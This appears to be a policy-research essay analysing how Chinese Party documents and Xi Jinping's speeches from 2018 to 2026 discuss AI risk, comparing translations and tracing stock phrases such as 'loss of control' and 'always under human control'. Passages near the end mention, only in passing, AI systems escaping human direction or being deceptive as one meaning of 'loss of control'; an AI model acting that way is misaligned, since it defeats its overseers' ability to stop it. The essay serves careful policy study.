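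The drafters did not put every measure with *anquan* in its name in the security part, so the word alone does not explain why the AI clause is there. The Decision has a good deal on the security of industrial supply chains, including chips and basic software, and Hutong Research's *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024) discusses it among the plans for economic development. This separate treatment also counts against the idea that the AI clause is about dependence on foreign chips, just as the generative AI clause counts against the idea that it is about censorship.

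That leaves accidents, misuse, cyber attacks and possibly loss of control. The subjects listed alongside AI don't rule out loss of control, and biosafety offers a rough parallel, since a pathogen can escape a laboratory and spread without anyone's help. But none of those subjects involves a technology that pursues its own goals, so a reader who sees that idea in the clause is getting it from another source.

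Analysts reached very different conclusions that summer, partly because they looked at different clauses. Hutong Research, a consultancy, told its clients on 22 July that Beijing still saw AI governance through a "content-centric lens". It argued, sensibly, that China had a head start in regulating online content, that success had made regulators stick to a familiar method, and that the 2023 rules on generative AI borrowed from earlier ones on algorithms and deepfakes. But it discussed the generative AI clause without mentioning the one on safety. China Media Project read the two together, treating the safety system as a way to achieve the aim on generative AI, although the drafters had put them in separate sections. The Economist, as described below, built its case on the safety clause and left out the one on generative AI.

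### What Party writers published afterwards

The Party normally follows a Decision with material that explains it to officials. Sheehan describes two such texts on the clause. An official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but none of the frontier risks that Western specialists discuss. A later article in *People's Daily* came much closer to those, stressing the dangers of large models and calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

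The explainer's list of risks is old, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the leadership had more ordinary risks in mind. The State Council's 2017 *New Generation AI Development Plan* named changes to employment, violations of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations in a single sentence about what AI might bring, and the explainer appears to reuse that sentence. We can therefore infer little about which risks worried anyone in 2024, though the reuse does suggest that nobody senior had yet supplied a new list or insisted on adding loss of control.

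The *People's Daily* article is more specific than the other text and is better evidence of concern about frontier AI, but it has less authority. "Controllability" can mean independence from foreign suppliers, but here it refers to the model itself and appears alongside "frontier safety technology", so the natural meaning is that the model should do what people want. Sheehan calls the article an op-ed, though, so by Godwin and Miller's rule it does not speak for the newspaper.

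Sheehan's July thread on the clause included the words "Big deal, imho". By 27 August, when he had the explanations, he described a "mixed picture" and said it remained unclear which risks the Party had in mind. The later judgment is the better one to quote because it takes more evidence into account.

*100 Questions* (学习辅导百问) is a handbook compiled by two publishing houses, one belonging to the Party's Propaganda Department and the other to its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. According to CSIS, the compilers wanted to help readers understand the plenum and carry out its decisions. The handbook's authority comes from those two departments, and CSIS names no member of the leadership among the compilers.

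A typical entry in the handbook opens with a line from the Decision, explains why the measure is necessary and finishes with a list of tasks. This format makes every measure sound pressing. In the entry on the social credit system, for example, the compilers call improvement "an urgent task" and an "inevitable choice". If the handbook describes AI oversight as urgent, that wording is best compared with its other entries, and it is very weak evidence that the Party fears AI.

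On 12 August, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, gave Xinhua an interview on what the plenum meant for cyberspace governance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he began his plans for AI with domestic large models and computing power, went on to applications in various industries, and then said that China would keep to safety/security "bottom lines" by developing standards. The minister most likely to be responsible for carrying out the clause therefore discussed AI oversight as part of running the internet, and put it after development. That framing is unsurprising in an interview about cyberspace, and a science minister might have framed the matter differently.

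Zhang and Li go further in linking oversight with growth. They accept that China needs the system to deal with AI risks, but they also call it an opening move (先手棋) that will remove institutional constraints and release new sources of economic growth. They want "responsible" regulation that helps society develop. Their paper appeared in a university journal under the heading of studying the plenum's "spirit", where authors are expected to praise the Decision, so their approval is weak evidence of what they think. Their reasons are more useful, because they show that six months after the plenum two state economists could present the clause as a growth policy.

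### Tracing the quotations in The Economist

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (August 2024) gave the boldest well-known reading. "Doomers" are people who believe that AI, left unchecked, threatens humanity's existence. The Economist reported that at the plenum Xi had sent his "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously", citing the clause and a study guide for Party officials as evidence.

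The Economist's account of the clause is selective. It correctly says that the plenum's report listed AI risks alongside concerns such as biohazards and natural disasters, but it omits cybersecurity, which appears in the same sentence as AI. It translates 监管 as "monitoring", the weakest of the available English words. It also calls the clause a reference to AI's "potential to endanger humans". That fits the neighbouring items well enough, but contaminated food also endangers humans, and doomers are worried about something larger. The article itself gives a reason to doubt that the clause refers to that larger worry. It reports that most of China's security officials saw falling behind America as a bigger risk than unsafe AI, and the clause is in the security part of the Decision.

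The study guide is the more striking evidence. The Economist quotes it as saying that China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" and that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind". The Economist also reports that the guide says AI must always be controllable and regulation should be pre-emptive.

The Economist's own article is the best place to get these quotations, because altered copies circulate. One repost for language learners adds vocabulary notes and Chinese translations of some paragraphs. A person searching for the Party's wording could easily mistake these translations of The Economist for the Party's original text.

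The next step is to find the guide's passage in Chinese, but a search did not find it. The Economist and the two most helpful accounts, both from Concordia AI, give only English. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) of Concordia AI says that the guide's section on AI emphasises forward-looking prevention and keeping risks as low as possible. Concordia AI's review of 2024 paraphrases the guide as saying that safety cannot be sacrificed for development, and that officials should strengthen "forward-looking prevention and constraint-based guidance".

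Even without the Chinese, these English versions resemble older official texts closely enough to suggest where the guide's language came from. One is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023 and China (2025) later submitted in Chinese to a United Nations panel.

| The guide, according to The Economist | Likely earlier source | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" | The 2023 initiative: AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity (人工智能治理攸关全人类命运) | In the Chinese, the subject is the governance of AI, not AI |
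| AI must always be controllable | The 2023 initiative: AI should always remain under human control | Very little |
| Regulation should be pre-emptive | The State Council's 2017 AI plan: strengthen forward-looking prevention and minimise risk (加强前瞻预防与约束引导，最大限度降低风险) | Very little, to judge from Ng and Concordia AI |
| China should abandon growth that sacrifices safety | A 2016 Party and government opinion on workplace safety: development must never come at the cost of safety (发展决不能以牺牲安全为代价) | The 2016 text is about industrial accidents |

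If these matches are right, the guide's passage consists largely of stock phrases, and the demand for pre-emptive regulation is five years older than ChatGPT, so it can't have been Xi's response to the scientists who, according to The Economist, were winning the leadership's attention in 2023 and 2024. The difference in the first row also matters, because "AI will determine the fate of all mankind" sounds like a prediction about a dangerous technology, while "AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity" is what diplomats write when they want countries to negotiate.

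The reused phrases still mean something, because the Party repeats wording it wants officials to learn, and moving a line from a diplomatic initiative into teaching material for its own cadres gives it slightly more weight. The guide also contains material that cannot have come from a 2017 plan. Ng reports that the guide refers favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. The summits in Britain and South Korea were largely about frontier AI, so mentioning them favourably to Party officials is better evidence for The Economist's thesis than any of the sentences The Economist quoted. The evidence is still modest, because the European law and the American standards deal with many other harms.

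### Whose growth is "uninhibited"?

The line about "uninhibited growth" has caused the most doubt. Taken alone, it could be about the economy. Xi has spent a decade raising security to the level of development in economic planning, and a guide to a plan for the whole economy could include such a sentence in many places. The *100 Questions* handbook, for example, warns local governments not to rush into "new productive forces", the Party's term for high-technology growth, and create bubbles. A journalist could quote that warning out of context and make it sound like a comment on AI, since the same entry names AI twice among the new technologies.

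The case that the line is about AI is stronger, though. Concordia AI puts its version of the line directly under the plenum's call for AI oversight. It also joins the line, in one sentence, to the phrase about forward-looking prevention, which Ng places in the guide's section on AI. Concordia AI works only on AI, so it is unlikely to have mistaken a sentence about the general economy for one about AI. But Ng works there, so their readings are not independent, and The Economist may have relied on the same people.

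"Growth" then probably refers to the AI industry. Chinese officials have a stock phrase, 野蛮生长 (literally "savage growth"), for a business that expands without rules, which would explain the odd English of "uninhibited growth". If so, the guide was calling for AI companies to expand under regulation, as officials might say of online lenders or delivery platforms, and not for China to train fewer or weaker models. The resemblance to the workplace-safety formula also supports this reading, and it gives some support to Sheehan's view that the Party was treating AI as a public hazard, like a chemical plant.

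Officials also heard the opposite message that year. Sheehan cites a long-standing Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (again *anquan* in Chinese), and The Economist reports that the science minister, Yin Hejun, used an old slogan of this kind earlier in 2024 to press for faster progress, including in AI. An official could therefore have defended almost any decision by citing either the guide, to argue that AI must be *anquan*, or the minister, to argue that slowing down would threaten *anquan*.

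### Whether Xi edited the guide

The Economist offers the guide as a clue to Xi's own thinking because he "is said to have personally edited" it, but doesn't identify who said so. Ng makes the weaker claim that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee "co-edited" the study materials. Concordia AI's review of 2024 calls the text an accompanying Party study guide and doesn't mention an editor.

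If The Economist meant the *100 Questions*, the claim about Xi is almost certainly wrong, because teams at two publishing houses compiled that book. It more likely meant a separate guide, and Ng's description suggests how the claim could have arisen. A guide that listed the leaders of the Decision's drafting group as its editors would put Xi's name first, whether or not he had read the page on AI. Foreign readers could then conclude from the title page that Xi had edited the text himself.

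Such a credit would still show that the leadership was content for officials to learn these sentences, because nobody in the Party's publishing system would put Xi's name on a book that contradicted him. To show that he cared about the AI passage in particular, an analyst would need a draft with his changes or an official account of his interest in it. The Economist writes only "is said to" and names no source.

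It is more promising to ask who wrote that section. Guides to major Party documents usually collect chapters by different senior officials, each writing on their own area of responsibility. Knowing whether the chapter was by the minister of public security, the head of the internet regulator or the science minister would suggest which meaning of *anquan* was intended and which agency was behind the clause. Someone who gets hold of a copy should look for the chapter author's name before Xi's.

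## Comparing a Politburo readout with earlier ones

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Xi gave closing remarks at both, and Xinhua published a readout of each. An analyst can compare the readouts to see which words on risk Xi's staff kept, dropped or added.

### How a study session is made

Most of what outsiders know about the procedure for Politburo study sessions comes from Chinese magazine articles and lecturers' recollections, collected in Lu's *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (2007) and Gore's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020). The Party's General Office and its policy commissions may suggest topics, and Politburo members may suggest topics from the policy areas they oversee. Hart, in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (2021), thinks Xi probably has the final say.

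The relevant ministries then choose a lecturer and assemble a team of researchers, subject to the General Office's approval. The team usually gets three months. According to Lu, team members other than the lecturer sometimes write the text, and several teams may compete to supply it. The General Office and the Party's Policy Research Office check the final version. Officials then attend two or three dress rehearsals and advise the lecturer on volume, tone and pace.

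The session lasts about two hours. Under Hu Jintao, who started the practice in 2002, two experts spoke for 40 minutes each, the members talked for half an hour and Hu summed up in ten minutes. Xi usually has one lecturer, who is sometimes an official instead of a scholar, and some sessions have no lecturer. Xi also speaks for longer than Hu did. Gore estimates that Xi's speech at his first session would have taken 45 to 50 minutes to read aloud.

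Xinhua's readout gives the topic, the lecturer's name and selected parts of the General Secretary's remarks, but leaves out the discussion. The Party occasionally publishes the full speech later. Xi's November 2015 remarks on Marxist economics came out in August 2020 and were 4,300 characters long, roughly five times the length of his remarks in the April 2025 readout. If he spoke for as long in 2025, outsiders have read about a fifth of what he said.

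A session is a poor place to work out a new policy because the lecture is vetted and rehearsed and there is so little time for discussion. General Office staff told Chinese reporters that the sessions were far more useful for getting decisions carried out than for improving them. An anonymous ChinaTalk analysis of the 2025 session likewise argues that sessions usually "solidify and broadcast the leader's views".

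The broadcasting is easy to observe. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) listed the AI readout third among twelve compulsory items in its May 2025 reading guide for staff and students. Hart describes how the head of the intellectual property office led officials through Xi's remarks after a session on intellectual property. Ministries also sometimes cite a session in a later policy, as they did with the one on blockchain.

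Some lecturers remember more of a debate. One, surnamed Liu, told China Daily (2007) that the leaders sometimes disagreed and could argue vigorously. Zhang Li, who lectured on education in 2006, believed that the session led to more aid for poor rural students. But these accounts date from Hu's time, and lecturers have reason to think well of an event they spent months preparing for. Gore thinks the sessions under Xi are closer to a "political charade". A new phrase in one of Xi's readouts therefore probably comes from his staff or an earlier document, and an analyst should check those sources before crediting the lecturer.

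### The two passages on risk

In October 2018 Xi discussed risk in two sentences near the end of a long paragraph on everyday uses of AI, after covering schools, medicine, elderly care and smart cities. In April 2025 he again used two sentences, but they formed their own paragraph. The table sorts the wording from both sessions, taken from DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) for the first and the Chinese text that CSIS prints for the second.

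| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | AI should be "secure, reliable, and controllable" | The same three words (安全、可靠、可控) |
| Dropped | Safeguarding the people's interests and national security; research on legal, ethical and social issues | |
| Expanded | Establish and improve laws, institutions and ethical principles | Speed up work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines |
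| New | | "Unprecedented" risks and challenges; systems for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |

The formula in the first row is the least informative part. In June 2019 a national committee of AI governance experts used the same three adjectives in the preamble to a set of principles, and the notice introducing the principles gave them in a different order. Officials have repeated them since. Concordia AI read the minister Chen Yixin's use of the formula in an April 2025 essay as a hint that he was worried about loss of control. He may have been, but he would probably have used the formula even if he wasn't.

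"Unprecedented" attracted the most attention. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out in the DigiChina forum that China's leaders had never before described AI risks that way. In 2018 Xi had called the risks "potential", and now he said that AI "brings" them. However, translators use "unprecedented" for two slightly different terms. Xi called AI's opportunities 前所未有, "never before existing", and its risks 前所未遇, "never before encountered". The second term describes the risks as unfamiliar, which doesn't necessarily mean they are enormous.

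The change also looks smaller when compared with a text from after 2018. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Chinese diplomats had already said that AI brings both huge opportunities and risks that are "hard to foresee" (难以预知).

Xi did not name the risks, at least in the readout. An opinion piece by Zhang Xin on the *Global Times* website, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm grip on the initiative in AI governance"), lists biased algorithms, misuse of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, lost jobs and technology out of control. A signed opinion piece has little authority, but this one shows that a Chinese commentator could take the risks Xi mentioned to be mostly familiar problems.

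The systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) are a more substantial addition, because they give officials something to build. Concordia AI considered this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level document. Analysts disagree about where the phrase came from. ChinaTalk thought it echoed papers that China's new AI safety association had circulated at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks". ChinaTalk concluded that the thinking of safety-minded experts, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, was "clearly" resonating with the Party's top leaders. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and in the national emergency plan, which the government had revised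 in February 2025.

The emergency plan is the safer guess. Monitoring, warning and response are the ordinary stages of dealing with a flood or an epidemic. At a study session on public security on 28 February 2025, Xi also mentioned AI alongside disaster relief, workplace safety, and food and drug safety, according to *High Politics in China* (2026), a review by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. The 2024 clause groups AI with much the same topics. Xue Lan's possible influence doesn't show which reading is right, because he is also an expert on emergencies and lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. He could have helped apply disaster vocabulary to AI without persuading anyone that AI might end humanity.

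The February session shows that Xi still saw AI as a matter of national security, despite the words dropped in the second row. He discussed AI there in a speech that put the security of the state first. The phrase "peaceful reunification" was likewise missing from one text in 2024 while the idea remained in use.

Wagner and Zhou also thought it unusual for a high-level document to give safety a whole paragraph. The layout partly explains this. Xi's 2018 remarks fill four paragraphs of about six sentences each, while his 2025 remarks fill six of about three, so most subjects got a paragraph in 2025. The session's topic is better evidence of a change in emphasis. It went from the current state and trends of AI development in 2018 to "strengthening the development and regulation" of AI in 2025, as Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) translates it. The Chinese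 for "regulation" is 监管, the word used in the 2024 clause, and the organisers would have settled on the topic well before Xi spoke.

### Counting the sentences

For the totals below, we left out the sentence that announces Xi's speech and assigned each of the others to its main subject. The 2018 figures come from DigiChina's English translation and the 2025 figures from the Chinese text.

| Main subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
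|---|---|---|
| Developing, applying and supporting AI | 23 (92%) | 14 (74%) |
| Risk | 2 (8%) | 2 (11%) |
| International cooperation | 0 | 3 (16%) |
| All sentences | 25 | 19 |

Development took up a smaller share of the second readout than of the first, and almost all of the difference went to diplomacy. Both readouts had two sentences on risk, so its share rose only because the second readout was shorter.

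Even that small rise depends on how the sentences are counted. Half of the 2025 sentence about "unprecedented" risks is about opportunities, and counting it as half a sentence brings the share back down to 8 percent. Earlier in the speech, Xi told officials to improve the mechanisms for regulating AI, in a sentence that also covered innovation and industry. If both sentences count in full, the share rises to 16 percent. A translation can also omit a sentence without changing the total. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has 19 sentences like the Chinese text, but only because it splits one sentence in two and omits another. In the omitted sentence, Xi admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, which were one of his reasons for stressing self-reliance.

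Howard Wang's warning about counting words in a single document applies to these figures, because one sentence changes the 2025 share by five points. They are good enough to show that risk did not dominate the agenda, but any argument that concern grew has to rest on the wording.

### The line of April 2023

Comparing only the two AI sessions leaves out everything the leadership said about AI between them. The most important omission is a line from a regular Politburo meeting on the economy in late April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* quotes the line as 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险, which roughly means that China should attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks.

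One of the line's three short clauses is about risk, which makes it by far the most risk-heavy of the three texts by share. In a text this short, that share is weak evidence of how concerned the Politburo was about risk. ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* shows that the line follows instructions on electric vehicles, charging stations and energy storage. The passage is a list of industries to promote, with a caution about AI.

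Jiang and Feng of the *South China Morning Post* nevertheless began their report by saying that China's leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. That is a lot to infer from the six characters at the end of the line, 重视防范风险, which don't specify any risk. "AGI" is also the translator's choice. Heide notes that 通用人工智能 can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less dramatic idea that would include a chatbot.

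Beijing's city government issued two plans within weeks and evidently understood the line as an instruction to build. Heide found that the plans were mostly about computing power, which one of them called an "urgent" need, and about training data and algorithms. They also encouraged independent testing of models and research on "intent alignment", which means making a model do what its user means. City officials therefore responded to the clause on risk, but gave it much less room than the clause on development.

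The Politburo used the term "general AI" in 2023, but Xi's staff left it out of the 2025 readout, even though Chinese companies had made large advances in the meantime. This counts against Johnson's view, in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), that the pursuit of AGI lay behind both the 2018 and 2025 study sessions. He cites Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones" and his 2025 call to "win the advantage". Those phrases fit an AGI programme, but they also fit almost any ambitious technology policy, and Xi could have used "general AI" if he had wanted to announce such a programme.

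The two kinds of meeting also carry different authority. The 2023 line begins "the meeting pointed out", so it is attributed to the Politburo, while a study session readout reports what Xi stressed. A full comparison would include neighbouring sessions, such as those on cyberspace in November 2025 and future industries in January 2026. At the cyberspace session, Xi described AI as both a challenge and a help in governing the internet.

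### A stronger warning in a speech about industry

ChinaTalk judged Xi's 2025 remarks on safety "more forward-leaning" than those in 2018, and possibly more so than anything he had said before. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment went further in the DigiChina forum, where he said he thought the specific measures signalled "imminent regulatory action" and that Xi recognised substantial risks from powerful models.

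Others focused on different paragraphs. The newsletter Sinocism began its highlights with the passage on chips and presented it as bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia. Paul Triolo read the same passage as a response to an "existential threat", that of falling behind in AI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China was trying to win through the widespread use of AI rather than a race to AGI. Xinhua's headline supports these readings, since it mentions self-reliance and "application-oriented" development but not regulation. ChinaTalk notes that Xi used similar terms about applications in 2018, but much less prominently.

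Helen Toner noticed that Xi did not mention generative AI, large language models or agents, although these had transformed the field since 2018. His warning could have applied equally to a face-recognition camera or a frontier model.

These readings conflict mostly because the analysts compared the paragraph on risk with different things. The paragraph is stronger than earlier official lines on AI safety, but it is a small part of a speech in which Xi told officials to "redouble" their efforts to develop AI. Wagner and Zhou's summary, that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy, fits both facts. They were more cautious than Singer about what would come next, because the agencies that write AI standards already had detailed work plans and might not speed up.

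### "International" and "global" public goods

In the last paragraph of his 2025 remarks, Xi said that AI could be a 国际公共产品 that benefits humanity. CSIS and CSET translate this as "international public good", while Concordia AI, Loke and Singer translate it as "global public good". According to ChinaTalk, Xinhua also used "global public good" in English.

In September 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, met in Venice and called AI safety a global public good. Singer took Xi's wording as a direct borrowing from that group, and as a sign that ideas from the international safety debate could enter Chinese policy.

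There is little support for this in the Chinese text. ChinaTalk points out that Xi used 国际 ("international") rather than 全球 ("global"). 国际 suggests dealings between nations, which may favour some over others, while 全球 suggests the world as a whole. Xi's staff used 全球 in the next two sentences, for the "global South" and a "global" governance framework, so they had no objection to the word. They probably chose 国际公共产品 ("international public goods") because it was already a set phrase. Xi's 2022 Congress report applies it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

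ChinaTalk's other objection is more serious and would hold even if "global" were the right translation. The scientists in Venice called *safety* a public good, because everyone benefits when someone prevents a disaster, whereas Xi said that *AI* could be one and then talked about helping poorer countries acquire it. ChinaTalk cynically paraphrases his message as "work with China on AI, you'll get a good deal".

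The passage on international engagement is new compared with the 2018 session, but Xi's closing call for a governance framework with "broad consensus" (具有广泛共识) repeats the wording of the 2023 initiative almost exactly. ChinaTalk therefore overstates one point when it calls the passage "wholly novel".

### What the lecturers' views can show

Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, who lectured in 2025, have both spoken about the dangers of AI. ChinaTalk finds this encouraging and likens them to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneers who warn about catastrophe, rather than to Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who doubts such warnings.

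Gao's paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence came out in 2021, three years after his lecture, so it can't be why he was chosen to speak. A more obvious qualification was his seat on the committee that advised on carrying out the 2017 AI plan. His later essay on Xi's remarks about AI, which Beijing Institute of Technology listed as optional reading, was titled "Seize the historic opportunity of AI development".

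Zheng is an expert in computer vision, a former university president and a delegate to three Party congresses. He has called AI a double-edged sword and has said that people have used technology in ways that "cause disasters for humanity". His selection could suggest that the Politburo is worried about AI risk. But he has also named giving machines self-awareness and emotions as one of the field's three great challenges, an odd goal for someone who fears what they might do. Toner thought his selection showed that the Politburo had no special interest in recent advances, because he works in an older branch of the field and, as Concordia AI notes, rarely discusses large models in public. His career is weak evidence for either reading because it can support both.

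The more useful question is who else the organisers could have invited. Andrew Yao is one of China's most famous computer scientists and a leading Chinese participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Xi had sent him a personal letter of praise. Someone who wanted to warn the Politburo about the danger of AI would have had good reason to pick him. Whoever chose Zheng may have had many other considerations, but warning the leaders about frontier AI was probably not the main one.

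The preparation weakens the inference further, because officials approve the text and attend the rehearsals. A lecturer's private opinions reach the Politburo only if those officials allow it. ChinaTalk itself says that lecturers are there to bring "exactly what Xi expects". If so, the lectures would be good evidence of Xi's thinking, but the Party has not published Gao's or Zheng's. The legislature did publish a lecture from the same period, which Tan Tieniu, another computer vision specialist, gave to its Standing Committee. DigiChina translated it as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). Tan's text shows more about what senior officials were hearing about AI that year than Gao's biography does.

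## Deciding what "loss of control" means in the 2026 speeches

Xi used the Chinese word for "loss of control" (失控) in two speeches in 2026, one to the Politburo in January and one to an international conference in July. Chinese speakers use the word broadly, including for cars, fires, crowds and prices. AI safety researchers use the English phrase much more narrowly, for systems that act outside human direction, so a foreign reader may assume that Xi shares their worry when he may mean something broader.

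Even specialists have not settled what "loss of control" means for AI. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition in Chinese writing on the subject. It offers two general senses: either a thing stops working according to the rules or to what people want, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A chatbot that invents facts is out of control in the first sense, even if its owner can still switch it off. The second sense covers a stolen model, which its owner no longer controls but which may still work as its makers intended. Safety researchers usually fear a combination of the two, in which a system does something its makers did not want and they cannot stop it.

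### The Politburo in January

Xi first used the phrase in 2026 on 30 January, at a study session on "future industries", but outsiders did not learn of it for four months. The readout, which CSIS prints in Chinese and English, reported that Xi told officials to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险), without giving examples. Feifei Hung, in *China 5*, an Asia Society digest, described a session on better planning to correct the waste and duplication of the previous five years. In June, Qiushi printed the full speech. Where the readout had "related risks", Xi had listed technology out of control, ethical misconduct and misuse of data (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用).

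Here, "loss of control" applies to "technology". Xi (2026), in *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Sinocism's translation of the speech, names the fields he had in mind: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and "embodied intelligence", which means AI in robots and other machines. The usual term for artificial intelligence (人工智能) does not occur in the speech. The phrase "technology out of control" would fit an engineered microbe that escaped from a factory as well as it would fit a robot.

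The drafters may also have chosen 失控 partly for its sound. It pairs with 失范 (misconduct), which begins with the same character, and matched four-character phrases like these are common in official prose.

Xi's solution was a system of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same measures he had proposed for AI in April 2025. In January he applied them to fusion reactors and mobile networks too, so a speaker who mentions them is not necessarily talking about AI, let alone a particular danger from it.

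### The scientists on 8 July

Xi's next important remarks came at a national science and technology conference in Beijing. The last of the six points in the full text (Hubei Daily, 2026) is about ethics and security. Xi said that AI and other frontier technologies were developing faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑) was becoming more apparent.

Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) called this a rhetorical escalation from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xi did describe a problem that already exists, but he had stopped calling AI's risks "potential" by April 2025, which means much of the shift was over a year old. A double-edged sword is also a stock image for almost any powerful technology.

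Xi then called for ethical standards in fields such as AI and the life sciences, better monitoring and emergency response, stronger protection for key sites and facilities, and more Chinese influence over international rules. He said that science and technology should be "safe and controllable" (安全可控), but he did not use the word 失控 ("loss of control").

Readers who relied on the news reports missed the sword. Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026) leaves it out, and so does the passage on ethics in the agency's Chinese summary, which Hubei Daily printed on the same page as the speech. The omission was probably ordinary shortening rather than an attempt to hide the warning, since the People's Publishing House was selling the speech as a booklet within a week, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026).

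### The sentence of 17 July

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Near the end of his speech, he called on his listeners to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026).

The Chinese text, which Yunnan province's foreign affairs office prints beside the English, is structured differently. Xi said that the faster AI technology develops, the more important it is to set the right direction, judge the degree of oversight precisely, and improve measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施) in good time.

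The drafters did not specify what 失控 refers to. The sentence is about the development of AI technology, so the word could mean at least two things. AI systems might get out of control, or the development of AI might, if companies and countries raced ahead of the rules. The rest of the sentence slightly favours the second reading, because Xi made the need for these measures depend on the speed of development and put them after direction and oversight. But the first is the more natural meaning when the word is used about machines, and early in the speech Xi had asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think.

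Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS prefers the first reading. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum, Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems "running afoul". That is the better guess, but "running afoul" is broad enough to include a delivery robot that runs into traffic.

The verb is also a small clue. Xi wanted governments to "improve" (完善) these measures, which implies that some already exist. China's existing rules mostly cover applications of AI, such as chatbots and recommendation systems, and place only modest requirements on the underlying models. If Xi had those rules in mind, he was using "loss of control" broadly. But 完善 is so common in official Chinese that the drafters may have used it without much thought.

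### "Inherent and secondary" risks

Xi said more about risk in the second of the speech's four main points. He called for AI to be a "trusted tool" and asked countries to take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). He said they should set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI "always under human control". He ended the point by opposing governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

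内生 literally means "generated from within", and 衍生 means "derived". Arcesati thinks the distinction hints that Xi may be worried about flaws in the design of models, and perhaps about systems that behave unpredictably. The distinction does show that his staff were thinking about more than deliberate misuse.

However, Chinese engineers use 内生 for more ordinary problems that don't require a model to have goals of its own. In January 2026 Ma Jun of *Global Times* reported a talk by Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, on the "inherent defects" of generative AI. Wu's first example was the computers and operating systems that AI runs on, which will always have some security holes. His second was "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up, which he thought nobody could remove completely because it comes from the statistics of the training data.

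The pair of terms also predates Xi's use of it. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 had already sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from applying it and those derived from its application. Xi's staff probably took the words from there or from specialists who use such lists. His wording is still a slight advance on the "unprecedented" risks of 2025, because it divides risks into kinds. But a safety researcher who takes "inherent risks" to mean a deceptive model is picking one of the many risks the term covers.

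### Who does the controlling

The phrase "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) had been in official use since at least 2021. The same ten characters appear in that year's ethical norms and in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. However, the people who were supposed to do the controlling changed.

In the 2021 norms, the phrase comes at the end of a requirement that AI be "controllable and trustworthy" (可控可信). Before it, the norms say people should be able to make their own decisions, refuse an AI service, stop dealing with a system, and halt its operation at any time. Most of this is consumer protection for people who don't want an algorithm to make choices for them. The power to halt a system would also matter if the system were trying to escape, so the norms allow the safety researchers' meaning too. They have little to do with censorship or foreign chips.

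The 2023 initiative puts the duty on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, make their data more accurate, keep AI under human control, and build systems that others can audit, supervise and trace. This is closer to the concerns of safety researchers, because even developers will struggle to control a system they cannot predict. But a government that wants to find out who made a forbidden video would also want AI to be traceable.

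In the July 2026 speech, countries are responsible for dealing with "loss of control" through laws, monitoring and emergency response. The phrase directly follows abuse and malicious use, so an official could comply by catching fraudsters. It could refer to almost any kind of control, including the Party's control of public opinion.

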